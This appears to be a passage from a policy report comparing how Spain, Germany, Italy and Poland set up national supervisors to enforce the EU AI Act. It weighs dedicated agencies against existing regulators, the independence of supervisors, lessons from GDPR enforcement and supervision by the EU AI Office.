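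A company that AESIA fined today could contest the fine in court by quoting the preamble to the 2026 bill. There the government wrote that only a law passed by parliament, or a rule of equal rank, can define infringements, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. The argument that AESIA can already impose fines relies on its 2023 statute, which lets it impose penalties in line with European rules, and on the AI Act, which binds companies directly through its bans and sets a maximum fine of €35 million. But the statute is only a royal decree, and the Act leaves each country to set up its own system of penalties.

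AESIA can continue its current advice, checks and testing. But its power to order a company to change or withdraw a system is doubtful, because Spain had not finally designated it as a market surveillance authority by April 2026.

The AEPD can already act on AI that uses personal data without the bill. In September 2026 it warned a company that was considering an AI tool for screening job applicants (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). Two weeks later it announced warnings to two town councils over plans for video surveillance with AI (AEPD, 2026). These warnings presumably rest on data protection law, under which the AEPD can also impose fines. It cannot use that law to enforce the AI Act's own requirements, such as technical documentation or the labelling of deepfakes.

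## A dedicated agency or existing regulators: Spain compared with Germany, Italy and Poland

Spain has a specialist agency but no national law for enforcing the AI Act, whereas Germany, Italy and Poland all had such laws in force by late October 2026. Germany chose its telecoms and energy network regulator, Italy chose two government agencies for digital services and cybersecurity, and Poland set up a new commission. Of the 27 member states, only Spain and Poland clearly created a new body to supervise AI, although some countries had not finished naming their authorities in spring 2026.

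### Germany: the network regulator

The Bundesnetzagentur regulates Germany's energy, telecoms, postal and railway networks and employs around 3,000 people. It became the country's main AI supervisor on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline. The cabinet had adopted the implementing bill only that February, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The Bundestag passed it on 11 June and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, agreed to it on 10 July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons's *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

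The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) called the German approach "hybrid". Under it, the authority that knows a sector best supervises its AI, and companies keep their existing contacts. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) assigns AI in products to the product-safety authorities that regulate those products. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises any AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity, a wider remit than the credit scoring and insurance pricing in Spain's bill. The 16 federal states supervise the AI that their own public bodies use. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises most of the rest, including AI for managing workers and running critical infrastructure.

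The German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband, warned in its *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) that a company selling AI to schools might have to deal with 16 state supervisors, each of which could interpret the Act differently. The final law kept the states' supervisory role, though a state may transfer its powers to the Bundesnetzagentur.

Germany's state governments had asked for a more centralized system. In the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), they wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in regulated products too, but their request was unsuccessful.

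Germany set up a special chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur for AI in policing, migration, courts and elections, where Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires the supervisor to have the independence of a data protection authority. Its members are the regulator's president and vice-presidents. Nobody may instruct them in this role, the chamber's staff answer only to them, and they report to the Bundestag every year. This solution is cheap but slightly strange, because the same people run the rest of the regulator, which belongs to a ministry's portfolio, and they are fully independent only when they act as the chamber.

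The law also makes an exception for tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the Act. If the two can't agree in time, the finance ministry takes over the case, even though it is responsible for the authority under suspicion.

### Italy: two government agencies

Italy was the quickest of the four to name its authorities in law. Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) took effect on 10 October 2025. It made the digital agency AgID responsible for the bodies that certify AI systems, and the cybersecurity agency ACN responsible for market surveillance and contact with EU institutions. Financial supervisors kept responsibility for financial AI. Italy presumably chose ACN because it already had technical staff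 and experience of inspecting companies. The law was also meant to cost almost nothing, since the agencies had to use their existing staff and budgets.

The government took another year to adopt detailed powers in Legislative Decree 179/2026, which came into force on 23 October 2026, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. The data protection authority got only a small role, which it described in its opinion on the draft as limited to the sensitive uses in Article 74(8) (Garante Privacy, 2026).

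Both AgID and ACN answer to the government, and ACN comes directly under the prime minister. Speziale (2026) criticises the choice for this reason in *Le autorità nazionali per l'intelligenza artificiale*. The article assesses the two agencies against Article 70's independence requirement, compares them with the French model, and calls for independent supervision of high-risk systems.

### Poland: a new commission with borrowed staff

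Poland's Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI) is the closest parallel to AESIA, but its structure is very different. *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026) gives the commission seven members: a chair, two deputies, and one member each from the consumer protection authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator. Existing regulators therefore hold four of the seven votes.

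The chair is much better protected than AESIA's director. The Sejm, the lower house, appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent and can dismiss him or her only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction. The chair cannot belong to a political party.

But the commission depends on the digital ministry for nearly everything else, including its staff and office services. If the chair's post falls vacant, the minister decides which deputy fills in. Staff are legally independent when they act for the commission, but they are still the ministry's employees and probably think about that sometimes.

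The choice of the first chair raised the same worry. In Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), 22 civil society groups called for a published list of candidates and a public hearing. Łozińska's *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (2026) reported that the only candidate a few days before the hearing was Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director in the digital ministry. At the hearing, civil society groups questioned her about the commission's independence. The Sejm appointed her on 18 September, as Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reported. Like Alberto Gago at AESIA, she moved to the regulator from the government department that promotes AI.

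Krzypkowska said at the hearing that the first inspections would look at "undressing" apps and systems that judge emotions at work, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). Both concern banned practices. By the end of September complaints were arriving, according to the headline of her interview in Rzeczpospolita, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026). But when most of the law took effect on 28 July, its rules on inspections, enforcement and penalties did not yet apply, according to Digital Policy Alert. By early November the commission had held its first meeting and was recruiting an advisory council, according to its website, KRiBSI.

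| | Spain | Germany | Italy | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | AESIA | Bundesnetzagentur | ACN, with AgID for certifiers | KRiBSI |
| Kind of body | New agency | Existing regulator | Existing agencies | New commission |
| National law in force | No, the bill lapsed | 29 July 2026 | 10 October 2025, detailed powers a year later | 28 July 2026, enforcement rules later |
| Who appoints the head | A council that the ministry controls | Federal government | Prime minister (ACN) | Parliament |
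| Staff | Its own, about 55 to 70 | From a regulator of about 3,000 | From the two agencies | From the digital ministry |

None of the four countries is publicly known to have fined anyone under the AI Act, so comparing them can show how governments set up their supervisors, but not yet which supervisor enforces best.

### The case for a dedicated agency

People who understand both AI and regulation are scarce, so it makes sense to put them in one agency. The American lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for a specialist regulator in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The Spanish government expected AESIA to give other authorities technical help. AESIA's sixteen guides and its tests on Grok are some evidence that a small specialist team can do useful work.

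Germany is trying to get the same benefit without a new agency. The Bundesnetzagentur runs a coordination and competence centre, which lends expertise to other authorities on request and works towards a common interpretation of the Act. Scarce expertise is mainly a reason to have one strong team, and that team doesn't need its own president, payroll and building. The best argument for AESIA is still a fair one, since a large regulator can move its AI experts to other work during an energy crisis, whereas an AI agency can't.

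Companies and citizens also want one place to go. The AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) welcomed the German centre because it gives companies, especially start-ups, a clear contact. Spain's bill would have made AESIA the contact point for complaints, and the German law gives the Bundesnetzagentur much the same role. Under both arrangements, the agency passes many of the complaints it receives on to other bodies.

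Poland goes further, because its commission is the market surveillance authority for nearly the whole Act. For 150 złoty (about €35), a company can ask it how the Act applies to a particular system. The commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 in complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the company's own interpretation as the official answer, so an understaffed commission could approve dubious interpretations simply by being slow. The answer binds the commission, and a company that follows it is protected even if the commission later changes its mind. AESIA's guides and mailbox offer no such certainty. A regulator can give binding answers like these only if it has authority over most of the Act, and Spain's bill would have divided that authority among many bodies.

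The remaining argument for a dedicated agency is that AI might come second at a regulator with other duties, such as the Bundesnetzagentur, which also oversees power grids, or ACN, which also deals with cyberattacks. This is plausible, but these cases offer little evidence that a new body will concentrate on enforcement. Ten of AESIA's twelve statutory functions concern support and promotion, and Poland put "development" before "security" in its commission's name. An existing regulator can take on a promotional role just as easily. The Bundesnetzagentur's president, Klaus Müller, calls his authority an "enabler" for the AI ecosystem.

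### The case for existing regulators

The argument for existing regulators that governments take most seriously is their sector knowledge. All four countries gave their financial supervisors a role, either through separate powers or, in Poland, through a seat on the commission. A supervisor that has examined a bank's credit models for decades will notice things that an AI specialist would miss. The counterargument is that sector regulators may know little about AI, and that hiring and education, two of the most sensitive uses, have no obvious sector regulator with experience of testing software. Germany, and Spain in its bill, gave most of the supervision in these two areas to the central AI supervisor. The case for sector regulators is therefore strong for banks, insurers and medical devices, but much weaker for tools that rank job applicants.

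Existing regulators also have inspectors, lawyers and procedures on the first day, which probably saves some months of setting up. They still need a law, though, and choosing an existing regulator doesn't make a parliament pass one faster. Germany's old regulator and Poland's new commission got their legal basis one day apart. Italy named an existing agency in October 2025 and then spent a year settling its powers. After the law passed, the German regulator could start at once with inspection powers taken from EU product law, including remote access to systems, while Poland still had to find a chair for its commission.

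The evidence on cost is mixed. AESIA plans to spend €2.25 million on management support alone between 2026 and 2028, and a regulator with a working administration could avoid much of that. But the AI work itself costs money under either model. The AEPD expected to need millions of euros for its share of the work in Spain, and Kilian (2026), an expert statement to the Bundestag, listed staffing among the factors that would decide how well the German law works. Poland avoided most of the overhead by using the ministry's offices and staff, but this made the commission less independent.

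Supporters of using existing regulators also argue that it reduces overlap. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants already deals with data protection and labour authorities, and a new agency adds another. But Germany's 16 states show that regulators can overlap considerably even without a new agency.

### Does AESIA's tie to its ministry matter?

Data protection authorities can offer established independence, which AESIA lacks. In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board recommended that governments make these authorities the supervisors for the uses in Article 74(8) and consider them for other sensitive uses. The Board brings these authorities together, so it had an obvious interest in recommending them. Italy followed the advice for Article 74(8), but Germany did not.

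AESIA belongs to the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and AI, according to esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026). The Secretary of State both promotes AI in Spain and presides over the agency that supervises it. An official who wants a flagship AI project to succeed is not the best person to oversee its inspection. Speziale's criticism of AgID and ACN under Article 70 applies at least as strongly to AESIA.

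The AI Act can also reasonably be read as not requiring full independence for most AI supervisors. It allows "any kind of public entity" to do the job, and Ireland even named a minister as its contact point. EU lawmakers were explicit when they wanted full independence for data protection supervisors. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires "complete independence", as did the directive it replaced. The EU's top court applied that requirement strictly in 2010, when it ruled under the old directive against Germany for letting state governments scrutinise some of their data protection supervisors. Article 70 of the AI Act has no such phrase, and the stricter condition appears only in Article 74(8). On this reading, most AI supervision resembles ordinary product safety, where ministries and their agencies have long carried out inspections. Ministers also answer to parliament more directly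 than an independent authority does.

The contrary view is probably right that AESIA's structure is legal for most of the Act, as long as nobody interferes in its cases. The structure is still a weakness in practice, because a company or citizen who loses a case has reason to suspect political influence, and AESIA has no record of deciding against the government's wishes. The Spanish government seems to have accepted some of this criticism when it promised full independence in the 2026 bill.

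This weakness has little to do with whether a country creates a new agency or uses an existing one. Poland gave its new commission a chair whom parliament protects, while Italy chose two existing agencies under government control. Spain could address the weakness by changing AESIA's statute, without replacing the agency.

### What data protection shows

Europe has already tried specialised, independent supervisors on a large scale. Every member state has had at least one data protection authority enforcing the GDPR since May 2018, and critics have complained of weak enforcement almost from the start. In January 2025, the privacy group noyb calculated from the authorities' own statistics that on average only 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

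The number makes the authorities look worse than they are. Many complaints are unfounded or end in a settlement, and an authority can order a company to change its behaviour without fining it. noyb also brings many complaints itself and wants tougher enforcement. But even allowing generously for this, independence and specialisation didn't guarantee vigorous enforcement. Results also vary a lot between countries with the same law and guarantees. Spain's AEPD, for example, has a reputation as one of the busiest enforcers in the EU.

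Lack of resources is one common explanation, and it applies almost equally to the AI Act. The GDPR required governments to give their authorities enough staff and money, much as Article 70 of the AI Act does now, but many authorities still reported shortages. AI supervisors may find hiring even harder because they compete with AI companies for the same people.

Under the GDPR, when a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European base leads the case. Several of the largest technology companies have their main base in Ireland, so cases piled up there while other authorities waited. The AI Act has no such rule for national supervisors. If AESIA had its powers and found an unlawful hiring tool on the Spanish market, it could act against the tool in Spain even if the provider was based in Ireland. It would then notify the Commission and the other countries,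 which could object. This avoids a backlog at one authority but makes conflicting national decisions more likely.

Complaints are a third cause, but this one applies only partly to AI supervisors. People can go to court if a data protection authority ignores their complaint, so authorities spend much of their time on individual cases. Under the AI Act, supervisors must take complaints into account but have more freedom to choose which problems to pursue. A small agency like AESIA could use that freedom to focus on a few serious cases, as Krzypkowska seems to plan in Poland.

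### Moving supervision to Brussels

A third option is to let the Commission's AI Office do more. The argument for pooling expertise is stronger for the whole EU than for one country, since 27 governments are now looking for the same specialists. A single supervisor would also apply the rules the same way everywhere, which should appeal to anyone worried that Germany's 16 states might apply them differently.

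The Digital Omnibus took a step in this direction in July 2026. It put the AI Office in charge of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, and of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions for the latter, such as AI in regulated products. The AI Office would therefore supervise a tool for ranking job applicants that OpenAI built on its own GPT model, but Spanish authorities would supervise a similar tool that a Spanish start-up built on the same model. Grok meets both criteria because it is part of X and runs on its maker's own model.

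The change takes some of the most technically difficult cases, and the companies with the largest legal departments, away from national supervisors, which weakens the case for a large AI agency in every country. It also avoids a repeat of the Irish bottleneck for the biggest companies, although the AI Office could become a bottleneck itself if it doesn't grow.

The European Commission's AI Office is a less convincing choice for the rest. It can't easily visit a warehouse in Zaragoza to check whether the employer is using AI to read workers' emotions, and it knows little about Spanish schools or benefit offices. Moving supervision to Brussels also wouldn't settle the argument about independence, because the Commission both promotes and supervises European AI, and critics dislike the same combination in AESIA's ministry.
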